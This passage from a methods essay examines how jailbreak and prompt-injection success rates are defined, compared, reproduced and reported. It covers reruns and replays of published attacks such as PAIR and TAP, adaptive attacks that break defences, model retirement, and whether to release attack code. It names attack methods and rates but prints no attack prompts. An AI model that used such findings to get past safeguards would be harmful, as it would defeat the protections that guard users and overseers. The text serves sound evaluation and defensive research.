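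Success rates are also comparable only if they count the same unit. A rate may count attempts, test items or pairs of attacker and target, and the 97.14% reported by Hagendorff and colleagues pooled 36 such pairs. Papers can use the same name for different measures. Chu and colleagues use "Top-1" for the share of items on which at least one variant of an attack works, while the GPTFuzzer paper uses it for the success rate of the single best variant. If three variants each worked on a different third of the items, the Top-1 rate would be 100% by the first definition and 33% by the second.

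Readers often cannot tell which definition of success rate a paper used. Chouldechova and colleagues found that many papers define their rates ambiguously and that the published code often omits the calculation. Unless a study recorded the result of each attempt, nobody can convert its rates to another unit or budget.

### When a rougher comparison is enough

Chouldechova and colleagues exempt searches for faults, where one real success is enough, from their argument. They call this use an "existence proof".

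The exemption covers the claim that a failure is possible. Kaur (2026) shows in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that if the procedure would produce a false finding only 5% of the time, a reproduced failure makes the odds that the system can fail 20 times higher. When failures are rare, a search that finds nothing leaves those odds almost unchanged.

One successful attack is much weaker evidence about how often a system fails. Suppose a tester sends 520 prompts, the size of the public collection AdvBench, to learn whether a system fails on 1% of prompts or on 0.5%. A single failure would favour the lower rate by about seven to one, because the higher rate would usually produce about five. No failures would favour the lower rate by about 14 to one. If the rates were 0.1% and 0.05% instead, a single failure would favour the higher rate by only 1.5 to one, and no failures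 would favour the lower rate by 1.3 to one. Finding no failures in a few hundred prompts can therefore be good evidence about common failures, but it is almost no evidence about rare ones.

A single success also does not help anyone choose between systems. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest in which over 400 people made more than 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models. At least one attempt succeeded against every model, but the models differed sharply in how many attacks succeeded, and a buyer would want to know about that difference.

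Defenders of success rates can also reply that an imperfect rate may still correctly rank two versions of a system if both are tested in the same way. The formula for correcting a judge's errors supports this argument, at least for rates based on single attempts.

If a judge is more likely to flag a successful jailbreak than a failed one, and both probabilities stay the same across versions, the version with the higher true success rate will also have the higher measured rate on average. A developer choosing between two filters can therefore use such a judge even if it gets the absolute success rate wrong for both.

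The argument fails if the new version changes how well the test works. A model that has learned a new way of refusing may confuse the judge, as Claude 2.1 did. It may also resist the attacks in the test without being much safer. CAISI found an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet much more resistant than its predecessor to known hijacking attacks, the strongest of which worked on the new version 11% of the time. Attacks that CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed for the new version worked 81% of the time on tasks that weren't used to develop them. CAISI gives no rate for the new attacks on the older version, so the upgrade may still have been an improvement, but the new version looked much more secure against the known attacks than it was.

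The ranking of target models can also depend on the attack, even when everything else is equal. In the tests by He and colleagues, with up to 100 target calls per item, Best-of-N broke 54.5% of items on GPT-4o and 71.0% on one of OpenAI's open gpt-oss models. TAP broke 85.0% on GPT-4o and 22.5% on the same gpt-oss model, which reverses the ranking. ReNeLLM broke between 97% and 99.5% of items on all five targets, so it could hardly rank them. Kaur makes the general point that a test is informative only if safe and unsafe systems tend to get different results on it.

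A ranking of two versions on the same test is most credible when several different attackers produce it, each has had a chance to adapt to both versions, and the order holds across the attempt budgets that matter. The two hypothetical targets with an average success rate of 2% per attempt would tie in a one-attempt test, but a persistent attacker would break 91% of items on one and 5% on the other.

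| Claim | Comparison it needs |
|---|---|
| The system can fail in this way | None; one success that a person has checked is enough |
| The system fails less often than a stated rate | The failures found against the number expected at that rate, over enough attempts to expect several |
| One attack is stronger than another | Both attacks and the repeated plain request, on the same unseen items, target and judge, at several budgets |
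| A new version is safer than the old one | Both versions against several attackers that have adapted to each, with the judge's errors measured on both |
| A defence holds against a persistent attacker | Rates per item with and without the defence, up to the number of attempts such an attacker could make |
| A model is weaker on one topic than on another | Items of matched difficulty, or fair samples of real requests on each topic |

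## Repeating a study

Even a fair comparison usually rests on one run by one team, against models that may have changed since. Other people can check the result in three ways:

- In a rerun, they run the study's own code again, so the same attacker writes new attacks on the same target.
- In a replay, they send the study's stored attacks again, word for word.
- In a fresh attack, they test the study's conclusion with a different attacker.

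Suppose a study reports that its attacker got staff passwords out of 40% of the shop bots it tested. A rerun that also gives about 40% shows that the figure was not a fluke and that the published procedure produces it. But the rerun would also repeat any mistake in the design, such as a judge that credits made-up passwords. A replay shows whether the original messages still work on today's bots. If they fail, the shops may have fixed the weakness or blocked only those messages. A fresh attack shows whether the conclusion depended on the original attacker. It will almost certainly give a different percentage, so it can confirm that the bots leak passwords under persistent questioning but not that the rate is 40%.

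### Published attacks, run again

The largest recent check of published jailbreaks is Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak Foundry*. They built a system in which AI agents read a jailbreak paper and write working code for its attack. They then ran 30 attacks under the original papers' settings as far as they could match them. The agents could consult the original code for 22 of the attacks and had only the paper for the other eight. These are some of the results, as shares of test items:

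| Attack | Target | Published rate | Repeated rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | GPT-4 | 62.0% | 64.0% |
| DeepInception | GPT-4 | 41.6% | 42.0% |
| ReNeLLM | GPT-4 | 58.9% | 72.4% |
| TAP | GPT-4o | 94.0% | 86.0% |
| SATA-MLM | GPT-4o | 68.0% | 88.0% |
| ISA | GPT-4.1 | 72.0% | 56.0% |

Across all 30 attacks, the repeated rates averaged only 0.26 points above the published ones because the overshoots and undershoots cancelled out. The typical gap was about six points in either direction. Eighteen attacks came within five points of the published rate, and six missed it by more than ten. Some of the larger gaps may be due to chance. For example, if each ISA rate came from 50 test items, two runs of an unchanged attack could differ by 16 points or more up to about one time in ten.

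The procedure also favoured agreement with the published rates. When a repeated rate fell more than ten points below the published one, Fang and colleagues had another agent look for the cause and correct the code, but they did nothing similar when a rate came out too high. This step reduced the average shortfall on six difficult attacks from 16.2 points to 7.6. Without it, the overall average would have been one or two points below the published rates, still close.

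The original code made a large difference for some attacks. In a test on five of them, the agents averaged 66.5% with the paper alone and 86.3% with both the paper and the code, compared with a published average of 77.0%. For one attack, GTA, they reached about 51% without the code and 100% with it, matching the published rate. A team that had only the GTA paper could easily have concluded that the published result was false. Fang and colleagues chose some of the five attacks because the repeated rates were so far above the published ones, so having the code probably helps less in most cases.

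An attack may fail against newer models even if its published results can be reproduced. Fang and colleagues also ran all 30 attacks on ten models with a single judge. TAP and DeepInception never succeeded against GPT-5.1, although another of the attacks succeeded on 94% of test items. The original results were accurate for the models tested, but a reader would learn little about GPT-5.1 from them.

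Attempts to repeat whole studies have gone worse. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance* (2025) examined 85 software-engineering articles that used language models. Eighteen used OpenAI models and published their materials, which were complete enough to run in only five cases. None of the five could be fully reproduced, though two appeared partly reproducible. Reproducing a whole study is harder than matching one success rate per attack, though these articles had no withheld jailbreaks to replace.

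The easiest way to repeat a study is to redo only the judging. Franco's *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, for example, reported a success rate for TAP against Opus 4.8 of 11.51% with three judges and 8.52% with five, apparently for the same attempts. If the replies are saved, this check is possible even after the target model becomes unavailable. *JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) released 330 replies with human labels, which anyone can use to test a new judge without attacking a model.

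### Models and filters that change

A hosted model runs on its provider's computers, and the provider can alter it or switch it off. Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*, checked how this affected 74,029 papers on language processing. Of the 20,575 that used a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, 71.6% relied on at least one version that the provider had since marked for retirement. By June 2026, providers had shut down at least one version used in 34.3% of them, and every closed model used in 1,348 papers.

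These figures cover language research in general, and jailbreak studies may do better or worse. A jailbreak study can depend on three hosted models, the target, the attacker and the judge. If the target disappears, nobody can rerun the study or replay its attacks, and a new attack on the target's successor tests a different model. If only the attacker disappears, researchers can still replay the stored attacks. If only the judge disappears, another judge can score the saved replies, though its scores may differ from the original ones.

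*How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (Sarkar, 2026) compared how consistently eight models picked out the structure of a prompt. The company hosting the models withdrew four of them within ten weeks. All eight were openly available, but Sarkar had used the hosted service, so the study could not be rerun as designed.

A model can also change while keeping its name. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026) notes that hosted services may add guardrails and system prompts that users cannot see, and may update them without notice. Dong and colleagues found that only 14% of mentions of closed models gave an exact version. They add that the same model can behave differently when accessed through a cloud company or a reseller, and that some resellers may supply a different model. Franco used a hosted gateway to access the Anthropic models, so anyone repeating that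 work should use the same route or check that another gives similar results.

Filters can change faster than models. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) sets out how a hypothetical developer might argue that its safeguards are adequate. The developer patches newly found weaknesses every 24 hours, so a ten-day study of its product would test about ten versions of the defences. If the researchers tested one attack in the first week and another in the second, the later attack could look weaker only because the defences had improved. Running the attacks in a mixed order avoids this problem, but the final success rate still combines results from several versions.

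*JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) trained a jailbreak detector on one month of labelled data and tracked it for nine more. The detector's accuracy declined as providers trained their models against known jailbreaks and users responded with new ones. A stored set of attacks also becomes outdated, so a good result on an old set is increasingly weak evidence of resistance to the attacks people are trying now.

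Open weights solve part of the problem. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) points out that a downloaded model stays fixed, so anyone with enough computing power can run the same version years later. *Large Language Models for Software Engineering* (2025) suggests that studies of closed models include at least one open model. In a jailbreak study, outsiders could then check the attacker, the code and the judge, but not the attack success rate for the closed product, because they still could not reproduce its filters.

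### The same input, a different answer

Models usually generate text partly at random, so the same message can produce a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. Sarkar sent models identical requests with caching off, so that the service could not return a stored answer. Every run found the same elements in only 35 of 127 combinations of model and prompt. Even setting the temperature to zero, which is meant to remove the randomness, does not guarantee identical answers.

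A replay should therefore send each stored attack several times. An attack that works 30% of the time will fail on a single try 70% of the time, but it will fail ten tries in a row only about 3% of the time. Nguyen and colleagues recommend reporting how unsafe answers accumulate over repeated requests, because a model that refuses once can still answer unsafely later.

Chance also affects rankings. When Sarkar repeatedly drew new samples from the same prompts, the model in last place stayed there 99% of the time, but each of the top two kept its position only 68% of the time, so the data could not establish which model was best. The choice between two ways of combining overlapping batches of data also changed the results for four of the eight models, and another team could just as reasonably have made the other choice.

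When an attacker searches for jailbreaks, only a complete new run shows how much the result depended on luck. Panfilov and colleagues did two separate runs against the safety classifier, which ended with similar success rates but very different attack methods, so it is unlikely that the result depended on one lucky discovery. However, both runs used the same agent model, library and test items, so a repeat by an independent team with another agent would be stronger confirmation.

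### Why a replay flatters a defence

A replay is the easiest test to repeat, because the attacks stay the same and only the target's answers vary. But fixed attacks are a poor test of a defence, because developers who have seen them can train a model or filter to recognise them. The success rate can then fall to zero while slightly different attacks still work.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested how far this had distorted published results. They attacked 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences, but attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. For two defences against prompt injection, a standard fixed set of attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while an adaptive search succeeded more than 95%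 of the time. Nasr and colleagues checked the attacks by hand to make sure that the scoring had not counted failed attacks as successes.

They gave the attacker a great deal of computing power and chose the method they thought most likely to beat each defence. Their results therefore show that a determined attacker can break these defences, but not how much effort an ordinary one would need. A defence that stops low-effort attacks may still be worth having. But the results show that a low replay rate is not evidence that a defence is robust.

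Anvil's tests of Anthropic's filters showed the same effect on a smaller scale, with replay results improving far more than adaptive ones. The problem can also arise when the attacks are not identical. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, from an industry and academic group that runs shared AI tests, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) applied known kinds of jailbreak to harmful requests and compared the results with those for the plain requests. Three of the eight models gave fewer unsafe answers to the jailbreaks than to the plain requests. Maple and colleagues suggest possible explanations including real robustness, judging errors and refusals triggered by the style of a jailbreak. A model that refuses for the last reason would do well on any test built from familiar attacks.

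An adaptive attack is more informative but harder to repeat. Each message depends on the replies before it, so a small random difference early on can change the rest of the attack. The outcome also depends on the attacker model, the budget and often the skill of the people who set up the attack. If a second team fails to break the defence, the first result may have been wrong, or the second team may have been less capable.

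This difficulty mostly affects claims that a defence works. When an adaptive attacker succeeds, the researchers can store the winning attack, and others can replay it against the same version of the defence without having to find it again. If the attacker fails, there is nothing to replay, and the only useful check is for other attackers to try. A developer can sensibly replay stored attacks after every update to check that old weaknesses have not returned, and run a new adaptive attack before claiming that the system is robust.

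### Releasing or withholding the attacks

Maple and colleagues give two reasons for withholding attacks. Exact prompts and reusable code reduce the effort and skill needed for misuse, especially against open-weight models, which nobody can patch centrally once people have downloaded them. Publication also makes the test less reliable, because developers can train on the prompts and raise their scores without making their models safer. Since nobody can withdraw a published attack, Maple and colleagues judged each item by the worst realistic harm it could do.

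The scientific reason to release a study's materials is that outsiders cannot otherwise tell a sound result from a mistake. The judge may have counted failed attacks as successes, the attacker may have exploited the scoring, or the code may differ from what the paper describes. Outside checks matter most when a company tests its own product with its own attacker, because it has an interest in the result.

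Withholding an attack's code while describing the method in detail may do little to stop a capable attacker, at least when the method is simple. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, the agents worked from the papers alone to rebuild the eight attacks that had no usable official code, and came within 12 points of every published success rate. Across all the attacks in the study, they took an average of 28 minutes to build each one. For a complicated attack like GTA, missing code can halve the success rate, but it hinders honest researchers just as much. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that their own system, whose code is public, could make misuse easier.

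The main studies have made different choices, which determine what an outsider can check:

| Work | What outsiders can get | What they can check |
|---|---|---|
| *Claudini* | The attack methods and evaluation code, for open-weight targets | The reported rates, and whether other attackers do better |
| GPT-Red | A description and results | Whether GPT-5.6 Sol resists other attackers, but not the rates for GPT-Red |
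| MLCommons benchmark | Scoring rules, measured judge errors and grouped results | Whether the open-weight targets resist other attacks; only approved reviewers can check the reported rates |
| Franco's study | The attack software, detailed counts and shortened examples | Whether a similar run gives similar rates, as long as the target models remain available |

OpenAI says it keeps GPT-Red separate from the models it deploys so that adversaries can't use its malicious abilities. The concern is reasonable because an attacker model can keep producing new attacks after developers patch the old ones. But the company also ran the comparison with human testers on an internal copy of the contest, so outsiders can't repeat either side of the comparison under the same conditions. Releasing a sample of old attacks that no longer work would let outsiders check the judging with less risk than releasing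 the model.

#### Shared benchmarks

Shared benchmarks let teams compare results without publishing every new attack. HarmBench, an influential early example from 2024, provided a standard set of requests and a classifier to judge the replies, so other teams could test new automated attackers on the same requests and score them in the same way. JailbreakBench, from the same period, also required teams to submit their attacks.

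Both made studies easier to compare, but a fixed public test becomes less useful as developers learn its contents. Some newer benchmarks generate new prompts or control who can download them. A shared list also standardises only part of a study, since two teams using HarmBench can still choose different budgets, filters and stopping rules.

#### Vetted reviewers

MLCommons reserves its prompts, replies, human labels and scoring records for authorised auditors and researchers. It withholds even the names of the attacks, which gives more protection than withholding only the code but prevents the public from judging whether the selection was fair. Approved reviewers could in principle perform all three kinds of check. So far, a member organisation has reviewed the attack code, which is useful but less independent than an outside review.

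MLCommons also withholds each model's results for individual kinds of harm, because it cannot yet give them a proper margin of error. Its judges still make too many errors, and it has only 24 original requests for each kind of harm. Child-safety experts advised that each model's results for material on child sexual exploitation would help the organisations that respond to such abuse, and MLCommons expects to publish those results once it can measure them accurately enough.

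#### Government institutes

Government institutes can handle attacks too dangerous to publish, and developers sometimes give them versions of a model that other outsiders never see. They usually run new attacks, so their tests check a developer's conclusion more than its exact success rate. CAISI, for example, tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and found it much less secure than known attacks had suggested.

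If an institute withholds the details, the public still has to trust it. The institute can reduce this reliance on trust by publishing the exact model version it tested, the access it had, its budget and its definition of success, even if it keeps the attacks secret. Outside researchers also need to be able to run their own attacks, which is one reason for the safe-harbour proposals.

### A reporting checklist

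Most of the following is easy to record while a study is running but may be impossible to recover later. Several items follow a checklist that Dong and colleagues propose for all research on hosted models.

- Give the exact version of the attacker, target and judge, the service used to reach each one, and the dates of the first and last attempts. Include any retirement date the provider has announced.
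- Describe the filters, system prompts and access settings on both the attacker and the target, and say whether any of them changed during the study.
- State the attempt budget in calls to the attacker, calls to the target and total computation. Add the stopping rule, the sampling settings and the approximate cost.
- Report the result of every complete run, including runs that went badly, and say which data the researchers used to choose the final attack.
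- Count the attempts that safeguards blocked, by apparent cause, and give the range of success rates that those gaps allow.
- Give the judge's instructions and threshold, with its error rates on a human-labelled sample from the same study. If the instructions are too sensitive to publish, say who can see them.
- Keep every prompt, reply and verdict in secure storage, even if none of them will be public.
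- List what the study withholds, the reason, and how a qualified reviewer can ask for access.
- Explain how others could check the work after the hosted models have gone, whether from saved replies or from results on a named open model. If an exact repeat will be impossible, say so.
- Name anyone outside the team who has rerun the code, replayed the attacks or tried a fresh attacker, and report what they found. If nobody has, state that too.
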